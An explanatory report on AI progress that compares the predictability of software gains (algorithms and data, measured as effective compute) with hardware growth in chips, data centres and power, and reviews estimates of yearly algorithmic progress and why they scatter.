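# Algorithms, Data and Compute: Why Software Gains in AI Are Less Predictable Than Hardware Growth

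## What effective compute means

AI systems improve when developers train them with more computing power and when researchers find better algorithms and data, which get more capability from the same chips. The second kind of improvement is called software progress. Growth in computing power is comparatively easy to track because companies have to order chips, construct buildings and secure electricity well in advance. A better training method leaves few such traces. Software gains may therefore be more abrupt and harder to forecast than hardware growth, which matters to anyone deciding how large a training run should be or predicting its results.

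Researchers compare software gains with hardware growth by expressing both as effective compute, the amount of computation an older method would have needed to match a newer method's result.

### Counting the operations in a training run

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. During training, a program feeds text through the model, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. The loss measures the model's error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69,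 while one that always gives it a probability of one tenth has a loss of 2.30.

Each addition or multiplication in this process is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total for a run is its training compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived a short rule for that total. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so two operations. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, another four. With N parameters and D tokens, training compute C comes to

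C ≈ 6ND

DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), who introduced Chinchilla in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave it the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, which they put at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. For Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 5.0 × 10^23, an eighth too low, because it omits some operations, including those that relate tokens in the input to each other. The rule is still good enough for comparing runs that differ by a factor of two or ten.

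### Scaling laws and the shifted curve

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's loss to its compute, its size or its data. Kaplan and colleagues found that, when a developer divides the budget well between model size and text, loss falls as a small power of compute:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a fitted constant. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, or 0.966, a cut of 3.4 percent. Ten times the compute cuts it by 11 percent. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. When both axes are logarithmic, the curve is a straight line that slopes gently down.

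No real curve can go down forever. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds a floor to the formula and treats the whole law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ from one regime to another. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the floor in as well:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E stands for the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. The next two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and for training on too little text. Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget can reduce one penalty only by increasing the other.

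This trade-off led to a well-known software gain. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of Gopher, trained on more than four times the text with about the same compute. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0. The team also switched to a better optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters, so the comparison is not perfectly clean. The 20-token rule only minimises loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that many developers deliberately train small models for far longer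 because they are cheaper to run afterwards.

On the graph, a better method's curve lies to the left of the old one because the method reaches each level of loss with less compute. The horizontal distance between the curves gives the compute multiplier, which is the compute the old method needs for a given result divided by the compute the new method needs for it. Effective compute is the multiplier times the training compute actually used.

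If a method has a multiplier of 2, a training run of 10^25 FLOP produces a model as good as the old method would have produced with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The run's effective compute is therefore 2 × 10^25 FLOP, although the chips performed only 10^25 operations. On the simple curve above, the loss is 3.4 percent lower than the old method would have given for the same money. The new method could have matched the old method's 10^25 FLOP result with 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

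Gains in software and hardware multiply, because the multiplier applies to every operation. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated the combined gain from 2012 to 2018. They asked how much less efficient it would have been to scale up the methods of 2012, with more compute, parameters and data plus some tuning, than to train with the methods of 2018. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold, while the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition had fallen 25-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. Hernandez and Brown called this part of their paper speculative, and reasonably so, since it applies a factor from one image task to game-playing and language systems.

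A multiplier is meaningful only with its comparison attached. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the measurement for what they call the compute-equivalent gain:

1. Train a model efficiently with compute C, without the improvement, and record its score.
2. Record the score of a model with the same compute and the improvement.
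3. Estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved method would need to reach that second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

How much compute an improvement is worth depends heavily on the test. Using results from other papers, Davidson and colleagues estimated that the human-feedback training behind OpenAI's InstructGPT was equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 3,900 for following instructions, but gave no gain on many standard language benchmarks. Training on carefully cleaned technical text was equivalent to about 5 times the compute on science and technology questions and more than 67 times on mathematics. More training compute tends to help on most tasks, so an improvement with a multiplier of 5 on one benchmark is usually worth less than five times the compute.

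Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* distinguishes methods with a constant multiplier from methods whose multiplier changes with the amount of compute. If the multiplier changes, the two curves are not parallel, and a figure such as "2x" must specify the amount of compute, for example "2x at 10^25 FLOP". The essay *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* observes that the direction of the comparison then matters too, because scaling the old method up to match today's best result can give a different number from scaling the new method down to match the old result.

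### Algorithm, data or hardware

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions, first of money into operations and then of operations into performance. The rate of the first depends on hardware, and the rate of the second depends on method. A cheaper or faster chip improves the first conversion. A new architecture, a better optimiser or a better balance between parameters and tokens improves the second. So does better data, such as filtered web pages, examples written by paid experts, or text generated by other models. An essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI trends, uses "software progress" instead of the usual "algorithmic progress" because much of the gain that people credit to algorithms may come from data.

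Prices combine the effects of the two conversions. Hernandez and Brown cite a public contest in which the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Better algorithms, faster chips, cheaper cloud rental and more skilful use of each chip all contributed to the drop.

Skilful use of chips is harder to classify. A training program reaches only part of a chip's peak speed, and that fraction is called its utilisation. Engineers raise it by rewriting low-level code and rearranging how thousands of chips exchange data. This makes training faster and cheaper but does not change the number of operations for a given model, which 6ND counts regardless of how long they take. Because the same chips complete more FLOP per day, the gain appears in training compute. Hernandez and Brown therefore left utilisation, low-level code and lower numerical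 precision out of their efficiency figures.

Anyone who counts a utilisation gain both as added compute and as a compute multiplier counts it twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, gives the example of a company that trains at 60 percent utilisation and buys more chips. The larger cluster has trouble moving data between chips, and utilisation drops to 40 percent. After much work, engineers bring it back to 60 percent, a real improvement of 1.5x over the broken state. Suppose the purchase doubled peak capacity from 1 unit to 2. Usable compute then rose from 0.6 units to 1.2, a doubling, but an analyst who enters 2x for chips and 1.5x for software gets 3x.

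Analysts can make the same mistake with number formats. A new chip may run faster with less precise numbers, but staff may need months to make training work with them. An analyst who attributes the saving to both the chip's higher speed and the staff's work counts it twice.

The essay's author suspects that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, double-counts in this way in his public estimates of compute multipliers. This is an outsider's guess, and the author admits to having no experience of training language models. The point about ceilings is more solid, because utilisation cannot exceed 100 percent. A company at 60 percent can therefore gain at most a further factor of 1.67 by improving utilisation.

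### Catching up and moving the frontier

Suppose a laboratory reaches some capability with 10^25 FLOP, and a year later another reaches it with 10^24. That tenfold fall in compute is catch-up progress, which an outsider can estimate from release dates, benchmark scores and approximate training compute. Frontier progress is the extra capability that the leading developers get from a given amount of compute because their methods have improved. Measuring it requires knowing how an old method would have performed at today's scale, in a run that nobody carried out. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis, notes the irony that if somebody had done such a run in 2012, the comparison would now count as catch-up. In practice, researchers train small models with the old method, fit a scaling law and extrapolate.

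Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, in which a given performance costs less, from a performance effect, in which a given amount of money buys more performance. If every developer had the same methods and progress only moved the curve, these would be the same shift, measured horizontally or vertically, and one number would describe both. Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher", breaks this equivalence. Ordinary training text shows the student only which token came next, whereas the teacher's outputs include the probabilities it assigns to all possible next tokens, so the student learns more from the same sentence.

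Distillation can appear to save a great deal of compute. The Epoch AI essay cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities while its training took 3 percent of the teacher's compute. That is a multiplier of about 33 if only the student's training is counted, but including the teacher's training brings the total to 103 percent and eliminates the saving. A follower can leave out the teacher's compute because someone else has already trained the teacher, but a developer at the frontier has no better model to learn from. If the largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP, the essay argues, distillation makes it possible to reproduce the resulting capabilities with less compute but does not show how to get higher ones from another 10^25 FLOP.

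In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) compared distillation with ordinary training, using students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation did better when a teacher already existed or would serve several students, but only up to an amount of compute that grew with the student's size. For a single student whose teacher still had to be trained, ordinary training was the better use of compute. Given enough data or compute, distillation never produced a lower loss than ordinary training. Some students outperformed their teachers, and past a certain point a stronger teacher produced a worse student. A frontier developer can also benefit from training one very large model and distilling it into a range of products. So distillation contributes to both kinds of progress, but much more to catch-up.

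Followers also know that the result is possible, and often they know roughly how the leader achieved it. Together, these advantages suggest that catch-up rates overstate the pace at the frontier. However, the December 2025 analysis mentions that if extra compute yields very little improvement at the frontier, a better method could match the effect of an unusually large amount of it.

### Three meanings of variance

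People who call software progress "high-variance" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

**Measurement uncertainty** is the range of plausible values for a gain that has already happened. It is large because scaling curves are flat, so a small error in the loss becomes a large error in the multiplier. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, a 1 percent error in the loss becomes an error of about 22 percent in the multiplier, since 1.01^20 is 1.22. The choice of test adds more uncertainty. For image recognition, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* reports that the estimated time in which required compute halves can differ tenfold depending on the target accuracy. The error bars that the Epoch AI essay collects for yearly software progress run from about 1.1x to 300x. That range reflects how little outsiders know about the average,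 and progress itself could have been steady.

**Unevenness** is a feature of the progress itself, so perfect records would not remove it. A field that becomes eight times more efficient in three years may have doubled its efficiency each year, or it may have made no progress for two years and all of it in the third. In a passage that the February 2026 essay quotes, Amodei describes multipliers of around 1.2x as frequent, 2x as occasional and 10x as rare. If such gains simply multiply, one 10x gain equals nearly thirteen 1.2x gains, so which year looks good depends largely on when the 10x gain happened.

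**Forecast error** is the gap between the multiplier a developer expects from a method in a particular large run and the multiplier the run achieves. Suppose small experiments show a 2x gain and the developer commits 10^25 FLOP to a large run. If the true multiplier at that scale could be anywhere from 1x to 3x, effective compute will be between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer will learn the actual figure only after using the compute. The Epoch AI essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, describing many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

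A 10x discovery can be entirely predictable for the laboratory that holds it, if its small tests are reliable, and still surprise everyone else. Conversely, an industry-wide average can rise smoothly while individual methods fail half the time, because successes and failures average out across many laboratories. Error bars on past yearly rates are therefore a poor guide to the risk in one training run. The developer knows its own compute and data exactly, but still has to guess how the new method will behave at a size nobody has tried.

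## How steadily computing power grows

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate it doubles about every five months. Epoch AI gives the yearly figure a 90 percent confidence interval of 4x to 6x. Over three years, compute would grow 64-fold at the low end and 216-fold at the high end, which differ by a factor of 3.4. The published error bars for software progress span a much larger factor after a single year.

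Earlier estimates were similar. In 2022 Epoch AI estimated that growth for notable models since 2010 had been about 4x a year, and in 2024 it recommended 4x to 5x as the baseline for future growth. These estimates cover overlapping years and different sets of models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

Data on training compute are sparsest for the most recent models. In mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Fivefold growth over that year would have brought the largest run to about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Growth may have slowed, or companies may be disclosing too little for outsiders to estimate how much compute newer models used. Individual models can also fall well below the trend, as GPT-5 did when OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5.

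### More chips, faster chips, longer runs

A training run uses more compute if it has more chips, if each chip is faster, or if it lasts longer. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor for frontier models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69x a year, the speed of each chip 1.41x and the length of the run 1.53x. Their product is 3.6x a year. This is less than the 4.17x that Epoch AI measured directly for the same period, because many models are missing data on at least one factor. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 40 percent of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Utilisation may also have grown about 1.1x a year, but Epoch AI left it out because it had figures for only 22 models.

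Longer training runs cannot keep adding to compute growth indefinitely. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI considers runs of much more than a year unlikely under current conditions. If run length stopped rising and nothing else changed, compute growth would drop from 4.17x a year to about 2.7x. Developers could make up the difference by building clusters faster or by spreading one run over several sites, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5. So growth may well slow, but for a reason forecasters already know.

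### The machines behind the runs

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on 500 large AI computing systems and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's top ten when they started operating. Between 2019 and March 2025, the performance of these leading systems grew 2.5x a year, with a 90 percent interval of 2.4x to 2.7x. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6x a year. Power demand grew 2.0x a year and hardware cost 1.9x. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, a US government machine with about 28,000 chips that drew 13 megawatts (MW). In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, needed about 300 MW and had an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion.

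Training runs grow 4x to 5x a year, faster than the 2.5x growth in computing power. Part of the gap arises because the 2.5x figure includes government machines and counts only 16-bit calculations, while developers have partly moved to faster, less precise formats. For company machines, counted at their fastest format, the rate is 3.0x. Runs also got about 1.4x longer each year, and 3.0 × 1.4 is 4.2, the same as an independent estimate for the largest training runs from 2018 to 2024. Developers could also enlarge a run without waiting for a new building because, according to Pilz and colleagues, the largest company machines consistently had ten times the performance that the largest runs needed.

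The paper's data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but its extrapolations are specific enough to check. For June 2026, Pilz and colleagues projected a leading system with the computing power of 500,000 H100s (Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024), a power demand of 600 MW and hardware worth $14 billion. By March 2026 Epoch AI already put the New Carlisle campus, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at 690,000 H100-equivalents. Its power capacity was about 1.1 gigawatts (GW) and its capital cost $35 billion, a figure that may include more than hardware. The trend line was therefore too low, by a factor of about 1.4 for computing power and 1.8 for electricity. By November, Colossus 2 in Memphis had reached 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than the 1 million projected for June 2027. (The two sources measure chips at different precisions, which makes the comparison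 approximate.)

Hardware growth also varies. The combined computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6x a year in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT, and has grown 2.5x a year since 2024. In October 2026, Epoch AI saw some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023, but unevenly. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

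### Why outsiders can see it coming

The lead times for chips, buildings and power generally get longer as the amounts grow. Epoch AI estimated the delays at each scale:

| Step | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
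| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Much of this happens in public view, because builders need permits for construction, water and emissions, and satellites photograph the sites. To estimate a project's timeline, Epoch AI starts from the first land clearing and assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if there is no sign yet of cooling and power equipment. The method is rough. For example, it uses cooling capacity to help estimate a site's power use, and the real capacity can be twice or half the estimate. Still, the method gives a year or more of warning, because a site takes about two years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt.

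The record for computing power at a single site shows that growth can be uneven but still predictable. From August 2024 to May 2026 the record grew about 3.3x a year. This estimate rests on only ten observations, and it ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x when Epoch AI varied the data within their likely errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expected a Google site with 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027, one in Cedar Rapids with 3.5 million in November, and Meta's Hyperion with 3.7 million in January 2028. The projection shows a plateau of more than a year followed by a sudden jump, and it was public about 16 months before the first of these sites was due.

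Such projections are often wrong in detail. In the same June list, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, and by November its estimate was 1.5 million. An earlier Epoch AI essay expected Hyperion to arrive in late 2029 or 2030. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, which would normally have taken one to two years. The dates are off by months or a couple of years, and the sizes usually by well under a factor of two.

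### Shortages, power and export rules

AI chips depend on several scarce inputs. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* covers the processor, the advanced packaging that joins the parts, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits next to the processor and feeds it data. A shortage of any one limits output even when the others are plentiful. Epoch AI reports that AI chips took more than 90 percent of all HBM made in 2025, and that in early 2026 demand exceeded supply and prices spiked. With so little HBM going to other uses, chipmakers can get much more only if memory companies expand production. Shipments of some chips still grew despite the shortage. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, and their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were also faster.

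Power is harder to add quickly. If the trends in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* continued, the leading system of 2030 would need 9 GW, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial site uses. A company can have its chips delivered and still wait for a grid connection, a gas turbine or a transformer. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that suppliers of such equipment would have to build new factories, which pay for themselves only if AI demand lasts 10 to 30 years, so suppliers have reason to expand more cautiously than their customers would like. Developers partly avoid the problem by building in places such as Texas, where natural gas is abundant and, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, there is less red tape. As of September 2026, the waits had not stopped the leaders from expanding. According to Epoch AI's *AI data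 centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

Export rules can change much faster than construction schedules. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, where developers have to rely on weaker chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had a computing capacity of roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. The rules also make hardware harder to count. For 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

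Lead times could also slow growth more generally. Epoch AI argued that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds about a year of delay, and that investors will want to see returns before they pay for the next step. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as the trend would suggest. Training runs could grow faster than a company's stock of compute for a year or two if the company gave them a larger share of it. Leading developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 percent of global AI compute at the end of 2025. But neither share can exceed 100 percent, so training compute cannot keep growing 5x a year if chip sales grow 2.5x. The more optimistic *Trends in AI* forecasts that current trends will continue through 2030. The disagreement is much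 smaller for next year than for 2030, because most of next year's data centers are already under construction.

### A 2x method against 100,000 more chips

Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s, which together can perform about 10^20 operations per second. If training achieves 40 percent of that peak, as Pilz and colleagues assume, a 100-day run uses about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose the developer's researchers then find a training method with a compute multiplier of 2, and the multiplier holds at this size. The next 100-day run has an effective compute of 7 × 10^26 FLOP. The old method would have needed 200,000 chips to reach that in the same time.

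The second 100,000 chips would need about 150 MW of power and $3.5 billion of hardware, based on scaling down the figures for Colossus. Delivery would take around half a year if a building with power were ready, and a new building would normally take one to two years. The method needs some experiments and new code, but no extra power or buildings. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 2x method equals about five months of growth, a 1.2x method about six weeks and a 10x method 17 months.

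Extra chips and a more efficient training method are equivalent only for the training run. The extra chips would also add memory, and after the run they could serve customers or run experiments, whereas a more efficient method adds no chips. According to Epoch AI, serving is often limited by memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read their memory. A method that halves the arithmetic of training may therefore leave the number of users a company can serve unchanged. The exception is a method that also makes the model smaller, as Chinchilla's did.

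Chips are also easier to keep from competitors than methods are. If a rival with 100,000 chips learns the method from a publication or a new employee, its next run will match the first developer's 7 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. If the first developer had bought more chips instead, the rival would need another 150 MW of power to catch up.

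## What comparisons of released models show about software progress

Outsiders cannot directly observe improvements in training methods, so they infer software progress from released models by comparing their compute use, performance and release dates. Studies of this kind from 2020 to early 2026 agree that software improves quickly, but their estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability range from 1.7x to about 60x.

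### Two ways to estimate the rate

The simpler method fits a line through the cheapest models that reach a fixed capability:

1. Choose a capability level, such as a score of 50 on an index of benchmarks.
2. Find the first model that reached it and estimate that model's training compute.
3. Go through later models in order of release, and keep each one that reached the level with less compute than any model before it.
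4. Plot the logarithm of compute against release date and fit a straight line. The slope gives the yearly rate.

Suppose the first model to score 50 used 10^25 FLOP in January 2024, a second needed 3 × 10^24 a year later, and a third needed 10^24 in January 2026. The compute needed for that score fell tenfold in two years, a rate of catch-up progress of about 3.2x a year.

The second method fits a scaling law with a term for time, so it can use models of every capability at once. The analyst starts from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss and multiplies the parameters N and the tokens D by factors that grow every year:

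L = E + A/(N·e^(g_N·t))^α + B/(D·e^(g_D·t))^β

Here t is the number of years since a starting date, and g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates of "effective" parameters and data. A program searches for the constants that best reproduce the recorded losses. Since compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D when actual compute stays the same. If the fit gives g_N = 0.2 and g_D = 0.9, effective compute grows by a factor of e^1.1, or 3.0, each year and doubles every 7.6 months.

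Analysts calculate the growth rates by division. For data, they estimate how much the loss falls each year among models of equal size, then divide this by β, the benefit of extra data. An error in β therefore causes an error in the growth rate. If the estimate of β is half the true value, a growth rate of 0.9 becomes 1.8, which means that growth of 2.5x a year appears to be 6.0x.

### Estimates from 2020 to 2026

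The earliest estimates come from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown rebuilt publicly available image classifiers and measured the compute each one needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, or by a factor of 1.7 a year on average. Their compute figures were accurate because they ran the training themselves, but the estimate covers only one task at one level of accuracy. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) instead used a scaling law with a time term. They found that effective compute doubled every 8.95 months (interval 3.55 to 25.4 months), which is growth of 2.5x a year (1.4x to 10x).

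The usual estimate of software progress in language models is 3x a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They gathered results for more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023, of which 231 had all the information needed for their formula for predicting loss. They measured loss on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first, broad training on large amounts of data. The team tried about 90 variants of the formula and tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. They concluded that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, which is a gain of 2.8x a year.

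The interval around this estimate has become much wider since the first version of the paper. In March 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues reported a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 1.8x to 6.3x a year. That interval came from their preferred formula alone. For the published version they updated the data and pooled the results of many formulas, so the headline interval now includes the disagreement between formulas. It runs from 1.7 to 22.5 months, which the abstract rounds to 2 and 22. Those rounded figures give the range of 1.5x to 64x a year that Epoch AI now uses. Without the rounding, the upper end would be 133x. The preferred formula on its own gives 2.1x to 12x in the published version.

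Benchmarks in mathematics, coding or science measure more of what people want from recent models, but the best models reach the top of most benchmarks within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale to get a longer record. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, so that a model scores 50 percent where the two are equal. Epoch AI uses the same approach for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score.

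To separate software from compute, the team needed to know how much capability extra compute buys when the method stays the same. They took three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models of different sizes and one training recipe, and fitted

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of compute and b is the quality of the method. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is 5.9, so the central estimate is 6x a year.

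The result depends heavily on k, which was estimated from only twelve models. With the same yearly rise of 0.297, the k of the Llama 2 family (0.20) would give 4.4x and that of Llama 3.1 (0.12) would give 12x. Ho, Denain and colleagues also recalculated the rise in b for each family and got 5x for Llama, 4x for Llama 2 and 20x for Llama 3.1, with intervals that together span 1x to 50x. They distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. A simple regression of capability on compute and release date gave 20x, and lines through fixed ranges of capability gave a median of 10x. Estimating k from all models together gave 2.7x, though the team expected this to be too low because it counts some of the gains from better methods as gains from compute. The team's central estimates from the same collection of data thus range from 2.7x to 20x.

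*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher, fits lines to data on models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. It takes compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The median line falls 16x a year, and a weighted mean, using weights Scher chose by judgement, falls about 60x. Taking other studies into account, Scher expects 20x for the coming year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 200x. A statistical estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), which Epoch AI lists alongside these estimates, is again 3x.

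In February 2026 Anson Ho, the first author of both Epoch AI studies, reviewed the evidence and gave a personal best guess of 10x a year for software progress, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x. The guess is meant to cover all training, including the later stage, called post-training, that shapes a model's behaviour and reasoning. He added that his number might change from day to day.

| Study | Data | Method | Fall in compute per year | Interval or range |
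|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | Compute to match AlexNet | 1.7x | none |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) | Image classifiers | Scaling law with time term | 2.5x | 1.4x to 10x |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 231 language models, 2012 to 2023 | Scaling law with time term | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Language models | Statistical model | 3x | 2x to 40x |
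| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmarks, three Llama families | Benefit of compute within families | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Same study | Combined benchmarks | Regression on compute and date | 20x | 7x to 40x |
| Same study | Combined benchmarks | Lines at fixed capability | 10x (median) | 2x to 400x across lines |
| Scher (December 2025) | Language models, 2023 to 2025 | Lines at fixed capability | 16x (median), about 60x (weighted mean) | 2x to 200x around an overall guess of 20x |
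| Ho (February 2026) | Earlier estimates | Judgement | 10x | 2x to 50x |

The intervals are not strictly comparable because some are 95 percent intervals from a statistical fit, others are 80 percent intervals from one person's judgement, and the 2x to 400x range is the spread between ten lines.

Ho has reasons to believe that training efficiency improves at least severalfold a year. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU exam questions, which Epoch AI converts into a gain of 2x to 5x a year. But he finds 10x a year hard to explain. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and the two designs do not look that different. Better data could account for much of the gap. So could methods that save more compute in larger runs,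 and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers experimental evidence for this second possibility.

### Why the numbers scatter

OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from these two models would imply that the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls fivefold every month, or about 244 million-fold (5^12) in a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues mention the pair as a warning. It is very unlikely that anyone cut the compute needed by a factor of five in that month. The two companies' methods probably differed already, and the extrapolation mistakes that difference for progress over time.

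The same thing happens less visibly whenever a line covers a short period. At a threshold of 45 on the Artificial Analysis index, Scher's line starts with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025 and ends that September. The fitted line falls about 330-fold over those seven months, which becomes 30,000x when extrapolated to a full year. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the threshold about a week after Grok 3 with far less estimated compute, and Scher acknowledges that methods did not improve that much in a week. Removing Grok 3 still leaves a rate of more than 3,000x a year, so that model only partly explains the high rate.

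Moving the threshold slightly can greatly change the result. Scher's lines fall 16x a year at a score of 40, 30,000x at 45 and 2x at 50, where only two models define the line. The weighted mean is about 60x, but without the line at 45 the same weights give about 25x. Ho, Denain and colleagues had the same problem with their own scale. Models with a capability between 1.3 and 1.6 gave 300x a year, and models between 1.4 and 1.7 gave 10x. The two ranges mostly overlap, so it is hard to believe that software improved thirty times faster for the first group than for the second.

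Compute figures are also often poor. Many developers no longer disclose them, so analysts estimate from hints about chips, training time or model size. Fitting a line through the models that used the least compute makes these errors worse, because if analysts underestimate a model's compute, it looks unusually efficient and is likely to end up on the line. An early draft of Scher's analysis gave about 200x a year because of a few low-compute outliers, including two models with wrong database entries. Missing figures can also distort the trend. OpenAI's o1 came out before Grok 3 and performed similarly, possibly with less compute. Without a good compute estimate for o1, the line starts at Grok 3, so the later fall in compute may look steeper than it was.

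Developers may also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which raises scores more than it raises general ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading companies had reported in their announcements with benchmarks they had not. Measured capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference that could easily have been chance. On the team's scale, 0.12 units corresponds to about a factor of 2 in compute, since e^(0.12/0.168) is 2.0. If a bias of that size all built up in one year, it would make a true rate of 3x look like 6x. It would distort an average over several years much less, and it could not produce a rate of 60x on its own.

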